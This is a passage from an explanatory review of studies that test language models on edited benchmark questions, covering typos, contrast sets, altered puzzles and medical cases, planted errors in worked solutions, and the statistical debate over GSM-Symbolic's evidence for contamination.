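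The reasoning settings differed too. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and note that its results are therefore a lower bound on what it can do. Golikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. A model that can use thousands of tokens can write out the decoded problem in normal spelling and work from that copy, which isn't possible when it has to answer almost immediately.

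If that were the main reason, more reasoning should also help with typos, but it helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly. Romanou and colleagues tested the model on questions with typos, deleted small words and extra spaces, both with and without written reasoning. These edits lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning raised accuracy by about a point overall but reduced the loss by only 0.4 points. The edits also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as graded by a second model.

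Zhu and colleagues found that typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy more when it used reasoning. They tested it on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with wrong-key typos in 10% of the words. Its accuracy fell by 9.3 points with reasoning off (from 90.8% to 81.5%) and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high (from 90.5% to 75.8%). Swapping letters instead lowered accuracy by 5.0 points with reasoning off and 8.7 points with it set to high.

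The samples are small, so the difference of 5.4 points between the two losses could well be chance. Its standard error is about 3.6 points if the 400 answers in each condition count as independent. The direction of the difference also varies by benchmark. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the loss was 23 points with reasoning and 6 without, but on questions about everyday physics it was 8 with reasoning and 16 without. A larger test is needed to show whether reasoning makes typos more harmful. But the loss of 14.7 points with reasoning switched on is much too large to be chance, so reasoning does not simply cancel the effect of typos.

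With plenty of reasoning in both cases, GPT-5.4 lost 3% on text that it had to unscramble from grids and reversed words, but nearly 15 points on ordinary questions with a typo in every tenth word. The difference probably comes from the kind of edit. Golikov and colleagues' transformations come with an exact rule that a model can apply step by step to recover the original. Typos have no such rule, so the model has to notice the error and guess what the writer meant, and sometimes, as with a changed digit, the text no longer contains the information. This explanation is an inference, because the two tests also used different questions. Settling it would require testing a single model at several reasoning settings, on the same seed items with both kinds of edit, and with enough repeated runs to show how often its answers change between identical runs.

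## Small edits that change the right answer

Researchers designed the edits in the previous section to keep the right answer the same, so a model can pass those tests by ignoring whatever changed. Suppose a model replies 7 to any question in which Ana has 12 of something and gives some away. It answers correctly when the question contains typos, mentions a nine-year-old brother or replaces the apples with tolmets, so it looks robust. But it never uses the number Ana gives away, and a tester will discover this only by changing that number.

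### Contrast sets and the consistency score

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned such edits into a general method. An expert makes small changes to a benchmark question, most of which change the correct answer. The edited versions form a contrast set. In one example, the model has to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. The original sentence correctly describes two similarly coloured chow dogs standing face to face. Changing "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three" or "similarly" to "differently" makes it false.

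Let x be the seed item and d(x, x′) a measure of the distance between two texts. The contrast set C(x) is a sample of edited texts x′, each paired with its correct answer y′, for which d(x, x′) is below some small limit ε. Gardner and colleagues relied on experts to judge which edits were small instead of calculating this distance. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it answers every item correctly, and in their experiments it also had to answer the seed item correctly. The consistency score is the percentage of contrast sets on which the model is consistent.

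Suppose two models each answer ten sets of four questions, and each gets 32 of the 40 questions right. Each set contains a seed item and three edited versions of it.

| Model | Results in the ten sets | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All four right in 2 sets, three right in 8 | 80% | 20% |
| Second | All four right in 8 sets, none right in 2 | 80% | 80% |

The second model can solve eight of the problems and can't solve the other two. The first gets some version of almost every problem wrong, which you can't see from its accuracy. If each answer had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 41% of the sets of four would be fully correct (0.8⁴). A consistency score therefore needs to be compared with this figure, which shrinks as the sets get larger.

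Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten benchmarks and tested the leading programs of the time, which were far smaller than today's models. A program that classified film reviews scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. Its consistency was 77.8%, close to the 79% expected if its errors on the two sets were independent, so here the consistency score adds little information beyond the two accuracies.

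It adds much more in a test of grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A program that analyses sentence structure scored 64.7% on the originals and 46.0% on the edited sentences. It got both right in only 17.3% of pairs, compared with the 30% expected if its errors were independent, so it got exactly one sentence right in 76% of pairs. This pattern would be expected if the program attached the phrase to the same word regardless of what the phrase contains, and Gardner and colleagues drew the same conclusion.

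They also checked whether the edits had simply made the questions harder. On four benchmarks, team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original questions and an edited version of each. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited versions, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points on the same benchmarks. The experts wrote their edits without checking which ones defeated a model, so the results do not have the selection problem that affected Jia and Liang's worst-case sentences. A good score is still weaker evidence than a bad one, because nobody can test every possible small edit to a question.

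### When the familiar method stops working

Changing a number in a problem usually changes the answer but not the method needed to find it. A model that has learned a method for one type of problem might also apply it to a similar-looking problem where the method doesn't work. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American school competitions. Twelve doctoral students edited each problem twice, changing as little of the text as they could, to produce a simple version with a new answer that the old method can still find and a hard version on which the old method fails.

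In one problem, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard edit, the three give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

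All 18 models date from early 2025 or before. The table gives the accuracy of five of them in percent.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Huang and colleagues highlight drops in accuracy between the simple edits and the hard ones of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Measured from the original problems, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3 points. Both models did about as well on the simple edits as on the originals, so neither depended on having seen the exact numbers in the original problems. A small model, MetaMath 13B, apparently did, since it solved 32% of the original problems that came from MATH's public training questions but only 7% of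 the simple edits of those problems. For problems from the test questions, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple edits.

The hard edits also make the mathematics harder. The students raised the degrees of polynomials, for example, or enlarged numbers until checking every case became impractical. A competent person who had never seen the originals would also score lower on the edited problems, and Huang and colleagues give no human scores for comparison. The drop alone therefore can't show that models misapply familiar methods.

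Reading the wrong answers gives better evidence. Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model failed the hard edit but had solved the original or the simple edit. Many errors were arithmetic mistakes or missed cases. In others, the model assumed that the original conditions still held or used the original technique without checking that it still applied. They inspected 20 errors by hand and put the share of this second kind at 40% for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sample is small, so the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths.

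The models rarely repeated the original answer. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard edits matched the answer to the original problem. Models also sometimes failed on one attempt at a problem and succeeded on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the edited seating problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and three of its ten wrong answers came from treating the new condition as the old one. Another problem originally required every whole number that satisfies an equation, and the edited version required only the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini found the solutions 10 and 13 and gave both.

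Huang and colleagues then put the original problem and its solution into the prompt as a worked example. This helped nearly every model with the simple edits. On the hard edits, it corrected between 24% and 40% of the large commercial models' errors, but it also made some correct answers wrong, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. So a solution in the prompt can mislead a model even if the model did not memorise it in training.

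### Puzzles that became easy

If a model fails after an edit that makes a problem easier, the failure can't be blamed on added difficulty. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

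Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3. For one colour to take over, the other two must both reach zero, so the difference between those two must start as a multiple of 3. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

The models, which ranged from GPT-4o to reasoning models from 2025, did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easy versions, where they often reused steps from the harder solution. Malek and colleagues then moved 64 of the easy puzzles to new settings while keeping the logic. The chameleons, for instance, became supporters of three football clubs who switch to the third club whenever two rivals meet. Every model did better on these than on the easy puzzles in their familiar wording, so the failures can't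 all be due to an inability to do the reasoning.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of their 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday.

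Nine models answered each question ten times. They got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones, and in 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles the model had looked for a trick. All nine did worse on the altered versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least. The pattern reversed among 100 adults, who got 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning, so the result may not hold when the same models use it.

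### Altered medical cases

Similar errors in medicine could affect patients. In July 2025 the New York hospital system Mount Sinai announced a study in *npj Digital Medicine* by Soffer, Sorin and colleagues, who gave several commercial models slightly altered versions of lateral-thinking puzzles and well-known medical ethics dilemmas. In the original version of one puzzle, a boy is hurt in a car accident with his father, and the surgeon cannot operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The usual answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The researchers stated outright that the boy's father was the surgeon, yet some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

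In the usual version of another case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. Mount Sinai's announcement gives no error rates, so these examples show that the failure occurs but not how often.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) edited multiple-choice questions from a medical benchmark by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked 100 edited questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Without this check, the answer key could have been wrong for the other 32.

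DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models from 2025. On the 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. The four models without reasoning training lost between 26 and 38 percentage points. One of them, GPT-4o from 2024, fell from 85.3% to 48.5%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning stays the same, so a drop in accuracy suggests pattern matching. But the edit changes the task. A model can answer the original question by comparing the options and choosing the best one, whereas the edited question requires it to reject every remaining treatment or diagnosis, even the second best. Doctors might find that harder too, and the study has no human group to show how much harder.

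### Questions that no longer have an answer

Some edits leave a question with no right answer, so the model has to decline or point out the problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) includes such edits in a framework that grades perturbations by severity. Golsefid altered the 100 school arithmetic problems behind GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of template variants, to produce 4,473 questions in seven families. Six families preserve the answer. For most of these, severity depends on how much of the text changed. The score is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts, and it determines which of five levels the question belongs to. A model's collapse point in a family is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unedited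 problems.

The seventh family has 389 unanswerable questions of five types. The table shows how often o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini declined to answer or flagged the problem. GPT-4o mini judged all the replies, including its own.

| Level | What is wrong with the question | Declined or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| 2 | It cites made-up evidence | 78–90% |
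| 3 | Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| 4 | It involves an invented entity | 33–67% |
| 5 | The premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

These levels only label different types of question, but Golsefid also averages them with the levels of the other families. On that combined scale, o4-mini's accuracy falls from 98% on unedited problems to 65% at level 5. Much of the sudden drop at level 5 comes from placing the impossible premises there, and it would move if they were assigned a different level.

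A question with an impossible premise can still have an answer. If Ana picks 12 apples on the surface of the sun and gives away 5, she has 7 left. By Gu and colleagues' definition, the question is answerable because its facts support exactly one number. However, Golsefid instructed the models in the prompt for these questions not to invent an answer if a question had a false premise or an impossible scenario. A model that returned a number therefore failed to follow the instruction, even if its arithmetic was correct.

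Phi-4-mini's lead is hard to interpret because a model that declined every question would score 100% on this family, and Phi-4-mini was the weakest of the four on ordinary problems, at 72%. A tester could check for excessive caution by giving the models the original, answerable problems with the same invitation to decline, then counting the unnecessary refusals.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses much harder mathematics. It sets up a competition to predict, partly from a model's internal activity, whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will still answer correctly when the problem is changed. Some of the changed problems are no-solution variants, in which a mathematician removes a necessary premise or otherwise makes the problem unsolvable. On one problem, Qwen3.5 went from 100% on the original to 10% on such variants, and Qwen3-8B did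 the same on another. The organisers chose these two problems to illustrate the method, so the figures don't estimate how often the models overlook a missing premise. The organisers' early attempts at the competition task reached 58% and 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

### Errors planted in the working

A tester can also leave the question alone and alter a partial solution that the model has to finish. This doesn't change the right answer, but a model that relies on the altered step will reach a different one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three reactions, using an example in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The tester changes the working to 5 + 7 = 12. The model may continue with 12, explicitly correct the step, or continue with 8 as if the altered line weren't there. The last two both lead to the right final answer, so the tester can't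 tell from accuracy alone whether the model corrected the error or ignored the working.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tried five kinds of alteration on 13 models, with 100 GSM8K problems for each. False arithmetic lowered accuracy the most, by 18 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from 2025, fell from 95% to 39%, and GPT-4o mini, from 2024, fell from 98% to 73%. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the error than without it.

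Two replies illustrate these scores. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half of the total. The planted line gave the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27. In another problem, the planted line read 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash calculated 33, noted that the partial solution "had a typo", and reached the correct answer.

Changing units partway through, such as writing 4 hours as 14,400 seconds, lowered scores by 9 points on average. Some of that drop may be unfair, as Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge, because many of the questions don't specify a unit. Adding a false equation and attributing it to the problem's author lowered scores by only 3 points. But one such equation, 40 + 5 = 4, led Ministral 8B to reinterpret a simple problem about daily squats and answer 60 instead of 45, although it never used the equation. Skipping steps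 lowered scores by about 2 points, and adding irrelevant ones lowered them by less than 1.

### Recall or an assumed misprint

When a model solves a famous puzzle but fails an easier version, researchers often infer that it has recalled the original. Fascendini and colleagues tested this by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. They were more likely to solve riddles they had memorised better (1.43 times the odds), but less likely to solve the altered versions of those riddles (0.76 times the odds). Together with the football supporters example from Malek and colleagues, this is good evidence that familiarity with the original contributes to the failures.

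But someone can recognise a puzzle and still notice the edit. A person who knows the cowboy riddle might read "rides out on Monday", assume it is a copying mistake, and answer the question they think was meant by explaining that the horse is called Friday. The closing question, "How is that possible?", makes a mistake seem more likely, because people don't normally ask how a man can arrive on Friday and leave on Monday.

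Neither the memorisation test nor the change of setting can distinguish between these two explanations. A model that treats the edit as a misprint would also do worse on riddles it has memorised, and better when new characters and a new setting make the original harder to recognise. The human scores don't help either, because people who don't know the original riddle have no reason to suspect a misprint. Fascendini and colleagues discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle, and this removed only 8 of 600, so nearly all the participants were apparently new to the riddles they saw. A fairer comparison would use people who have memorised the riddles.

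The misprint explanation is most plausible for edits that look like misprints, such as 15 chameleons instead of 13. It is much less convincing for the explicit statement that the surgeon is the boy's father, or for the transfusion case, because someone who meant "the parents refuse" is unlikely to write "the parents have consented" by mistake. Even if a model did silently correct the transfusion case, its advice would still be wrong for the family in the prompt.

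The wording of a reply can also help explain a wrong answer. A model can mention a suspected typo when it has room to, as Gemini 3 Flash did, but Fascendini and colleagues asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which leaves little room for doubts about the question. In the seating problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated the new condition accurately, then concluded that the three people only had to sit consecutively and gave the old answer of 1/12. It evidently processed the edit and then reasoned its way back to the familiar problem, which fits neither simple recall nor an assumed misprint.

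A simple test could check directly whether models fail because they take the altered wording for a misprint. The tester could add a line stating that the wording is deliberate and contains no errors, and ask the model to restate the question before answering. If assumed misprints caused the failures, most of the failures should disappear. If the model restated the altered question correctly and still gave the old answer, the misprint explanation would fail. The tester would also need to add the line to the genuine riddles, because a warning to read literally could make a model miss real tricks.

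## New versions of known problems

A template variant puts new names and numbers into an old problem. The result looks like any other school problem, whereas a riddle with one changed word can look like a misprint.

This makes template variants a good test for contamination. A model that has learned the method should score nearly as well on the variants as on the originals, while one that has only stored the old answer will fail. The drop in a model's score estimates how much of its original score came from recall.

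The estimate is too high if the new numbers are harder to calculate with, if the new answer key contains errors, or if the model got some of the originals right by luck. It is too low if the training text also contained other variants of the same problems. A model might also memorise the steps of a worked solution and put new numbers into them. It would then pass the test, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it had learned a method.

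### How GSM-Symbolic works

The best-known test of this kind comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, published in October 2024 and presented at a conference in 2025. They picked 100 questions at random from the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K and turned each into a template. For every slot in the template, they set a range of values close to the original ones, and they added conditions to keep the answer sensible. A common condition is that one number must divide another exactly, so that the number of children in a problem, for example, is always whole.

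A program checked that the original numbers satisfied the conditions and produced the original answer. The researchers read ten variants of each template. After running the models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants from each template, or 5,000 questions in total. They arranged these as 50 tests of 100 questions, each with one variant of every original. They ran 25 models from 2024 or earlier, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the accuracy of six of these models in percent. The last two columns come from further experiments with longer problems or an added irrelevant clause.

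| Model (2024 or earlier) | Originals | Variants | Two more steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the 50 variant scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. When they changed only the names, the average stayed close to the original score. Changing only the numbers lowered the average more and made the 50 scores more spread out.

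Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested longer versions of problems. In one template, a caller pays $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Adding a clause that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes brings the cost to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18. Most models did worse as the problems grew longer, but o1-preview did not. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose, though longer problems are harder for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes.

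### The undersized kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added statements that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

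Every model tested did much worse on such questions than on ordinary variants. The strongest, o1-preview, lost 15 points, and GPT-4o lost 32. Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on GSM8K to 18.0% on these questions, the drop of over 65% that the researchers highlight.

More examples in the prompt did not solve the problem. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved variants of the same question the model had to answer, all without the irrelevant statement. The models could have copied the steps and ignored the added statement, but the main models tested did no better. Some weaker models improved considerably. In another experiment, the eight solved examples came from different questions, and each contained its own irrelevant statement. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

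Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour may be closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to true logical reasoning. They hypothesise that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training text. If this is right, a model subtracts the small kiwis because similar wording in its training text usually called for subtraction.

Some of these errors may simply reflect how school problems are usually written. People writing them rarely mention a number without a reason, and the word "but" suggests that the small kiwis are an exception. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer, $60, counts the full purchase, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left out the donated items and got $39. A person might well do the same, but the study has no human scores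 to show how often.

One of o1-preview's errors is harder to excuse. Liam is buying school supplies, and the problem is to find what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The listed prices are current, so he owes $291. The model subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, which is last year's total.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the paper is still commonly cited. But one of the paper's two main findings has much more evidence behind it than the other. The losses from irrelevant clauses are far too large to be chance, whatever their cause. The losses from new names and numbers are much smaller, and statisticians soon criticized that finding.

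### Why 5,000 answers can mislead

Phi-3-mini scored 85.0% on the originals and 80.7% on average on the variants. Its 50 variant scores had a standard deviation of 2.94 points, so their average has a standard error of 2.94/√50, or 0.42 points. The drop of 4.3 points is about ten times the standard error. Mirzadeh and colleagues made this comparison with a one-sample t-test and found a significant difference for almost every model.

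The test treats the original score of 85.0% as exact, but that score comes from a single answer to each of 100 questions, and another 100 would probably have given a different one. If the questions count as independent draws, the score's standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 3.6 points. The drop is then 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) uses the paper as a case study and argues for a test that allows for the uncertainty in both scores.

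That test still doesn't account for dependence among the 50 variants of one problem. A model that can't work with percentages will probably fail all 50 variants of a percentage problem, so writing 50 more would add very little information about how the model does on other problems. The original problem is also related to its variants, and comparing two separate averages ignores this.

A mixed model solves both problems by giving each template its own level of difficulty. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, fitted one separately for each language model:

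log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × V + u_k

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The term u_k is high if template k is easy for the language model and low if it is hard. It is the same for the original and its 50 variants, so it accounts for whatever they have in common. The coefficient b then measures the effect of being a variant. Replacing the original with a variant multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^b, the odds ratio.

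For Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from 2024, the odds ratio was 0.43. If the model had an 80% chance of solving an original problem, its odds would be 4 to 1. Its odds on a variant would be 4 × 0.43 = 1.72 to 1, or a 63% chance.

To measure the uncertainty of these estimates, Długosz and colleagues repeated the calculation 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 templates at random from the full set of 100, with repeats allowed. They drew whole templates, not single answers, so each original problem stayed with its variants. An effect that keeps its direction in nearly all the repetitions is unlikely to depend on a few unusual problems.

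### How many drops survive

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the open-weight models again. Eight showed a statistically significant drop, and none showed a significant rise. But 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false alarm even if there are no real changes. A standard correction, the Holm–Bonferroni method, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Only Phi-2 passed, scoring 60.0% on the originals and 39.7% on the variants. The next smallest p-value, 0.013 for Phi-3.5-mini, was about five times its threshold.

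The other 19 models may have real losses too. All but one of the 20 scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and the average loss across all 20 was 5.3 points. With only 100 originals, the study could easily miss a real loss of that size in a single model. However, the agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be a little easier than their variants, nearly every model would lose a few points even without contamination.

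Adding more templates would reduce the uncertainty much more than adding more variants. If Mirzadeh and colleagues had written templates for all 1,319 test questions, the standard error on the original score in the example above would have been 1.0 points instead of 3.6.

The new run also produced some very different scores. For Gemma 7B, the original paper reports a drop of 24.4 points and the re-evaluation a drop of 0.3. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the models' files may have changed since 2024, or that small differences in the prompts mattered. In five cases, the original results table lists exactly the same variant score and standard deviation for a basic model and for the version trained to follow instructions. Both versions of Gemma 7B have a variant score of 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original problems. One set of results probably appears twice, which would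 mean that the drop of 24.4 points compares two different models.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply to Ivanova and colleagues. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They think a solver should get every variant of a problem right if it truly understands the problem, and every variant wrong if it doesn't. Changing the names should make no difference, so they take any variation as a sign that something is missing. They compare this to a pupil who can do all the primary-school questions on a test and none of the secondary-school ones. The pupil scores 50%, but nobody would describe each answer as a coin toss. They also say they should have stated their assumptions more clearly, and they leave readers to choose between the two views.

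The reply reasonably defends the paper's claim that the models are inconsistent, but it doesn't support the claim that scores drop. A model can get some variants right and others wrong and still have the same average on the variants as on the originals. Contamination should show up in the averages, where the size of the chance error matters.

Inconsistency by itself isn't very informative either. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 tests were more than 12 points apart, but its standard deviation was 2.99 points, and 50 draws with that standard deviation typically span about 13 points. The standard deviation would have been 4.1 points if the model had the same 79% chance of answering every question correctly, and zero if the changes between tests had not affected its answers.

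### The variants had larger numbers

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, a difference that has nothing to do with recall. At the size where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers up to that size is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had looked at the number of digits in the answers and concluded that the range had not grown significantly.

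To measure how demanding a question's numbers are, Długosz and colleagues add up the logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in the question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The sum grows by 1 each time one of the numbers becomes ten times larger. It also grows when the question contains more numbers.

In one variant, Valeria has 71 building blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 stacking rings. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings her total to 238 toys. The question is how many balls were in the tube. A version with 31 blocks, 8 animals, 9 rings and 62 toys in total takes the same steps to solve.

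| Version | Calculation of γ | γ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller numbers | log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 = 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 | 5.14 | 14 |
| Valeria's toys | log 71 + log 47 + log 30 + log 238 = 1.85 + 1.67 + 1.48 + 2.38 | 7.38 | 90 |

The difference is 2.24. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of γ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so this difference would multiply them by 0.74^2.24, or about 0.51. If the model had an 87% chance of solving a question with the smaller numbers, it would have a 77% chance with the larger ones.

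A reply from an early Mistral model shows how this can happen. The model added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, rather than the other way round, got −80, and replied that the problem contained an error. It had gathered the right quantities, and its mistakes don't look like those of a model reciting a memorised answer.

Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic errors were too rare to matter. They checked the sums in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But a solution contains several sums, so this small difference compounds. If a problem needs four sums and any error spoils the answer, 95.7% of solutions would be free of arithmetic errors on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants. Arithmetic errors would then account for 2.3 of the 7.9 points that the model lost in their results.

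When Długosz and colleagues added γ to the mixed model, four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant. In Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio for being a variant rose from 0.33 to 0.59, much closer to 1, which means no effect. In the smallest Gemma model, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. The number load explains little of the drop in that Gemma model, and the result lost significance mainly because it was already close to the threshold.

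Długosz and colleagues also checked more directly by removing the arithmetic. They had the eight models write a short program for each problem, which a computer then ran. Phi-2, the only model whose drop remained after the correction, scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. It could evidently work out how to solve the variants but had trouble with the calculations. Part of its earlier drop may also have come from the format, since it often gave no answer to the original prompt.

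The results for two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, fit the contamination explanation better. With the original prompt, both models lost accuracy on the variants, and larger numbers didn't explain the loss. But the loss was no longer significant when Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples. The original wording may have triggered recall, or the models may be sensitive to prompts in general. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

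The re-evaluation covers 20 models, all of them old and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It leaves out the four OpenAI models from the original study, the longer problems and the problems with irrelevant clauses. The finding that models of 2024 made the mistake with the undersized kiwis therefore still stands.

### New numbers for newer models

Two studies from 2026 apply the same idea to harder problems and newer models. *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RV-Bench, a benchmark built from 230 small programs. Each program picks random numbers, works out the answer and writes the question. Half the programs are based on problems from MATH, the collection of competition problems. The others are based on programming exercises from the website LeetCode, which the researchers rewrote as mathematics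 questions. Each program produced five variants of its question.

| Model | MATH originals | MATH variants | All five right | LeetCode originals | LeetCode variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (2025) | 97.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 100.0 | 92.5 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (2025) | 92.2 | 84.2 | 71.3 | 72.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.5 | 76.7 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 50.1 |
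| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 57.4 | 46.4 | 25.2 | 33.0 | 27.1 |

The middle column gives the share of MATH templates for which a model solved all five variants. DeepSeek-R1 got 92.5% of the variants right. If its errors were scattered at random, it would have solved all five variants for 67.8% of templates (0.925⁵). If it solved either all five variants of a template or none, as Mirzadeh and colleagues' ideal solver does, the share would be 92.5%. The actual share is 85.2%, which is much closer to the ideal solver's figure than to the figure for random errors.

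Hong and colleagues attribute the drops partly to contamination. Their LeetCode results make this less convincing. They chose LeetCode because its exercises are about writing code, so a model is unlikely to have seen them as mathematics questions. If recall caused the drops, they should be smaller there than on MATH. But four of the five models in the table lost at least as much on the LeetCode variants. (The exercises do come from a public website, so some recall is possible.)

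Harder arithmetic is again a plausible cause of the drop. In one MATH problem, a right triangle has shorter sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is 26. One variant changes the shorter sides to 16 and 10, and the same method gives √356, or about 18.87. Hong and colleagues adjusted the difficulty by hand and report no significant increase in calculation errors, which limits how much of the drop harder arithmetic can explain.

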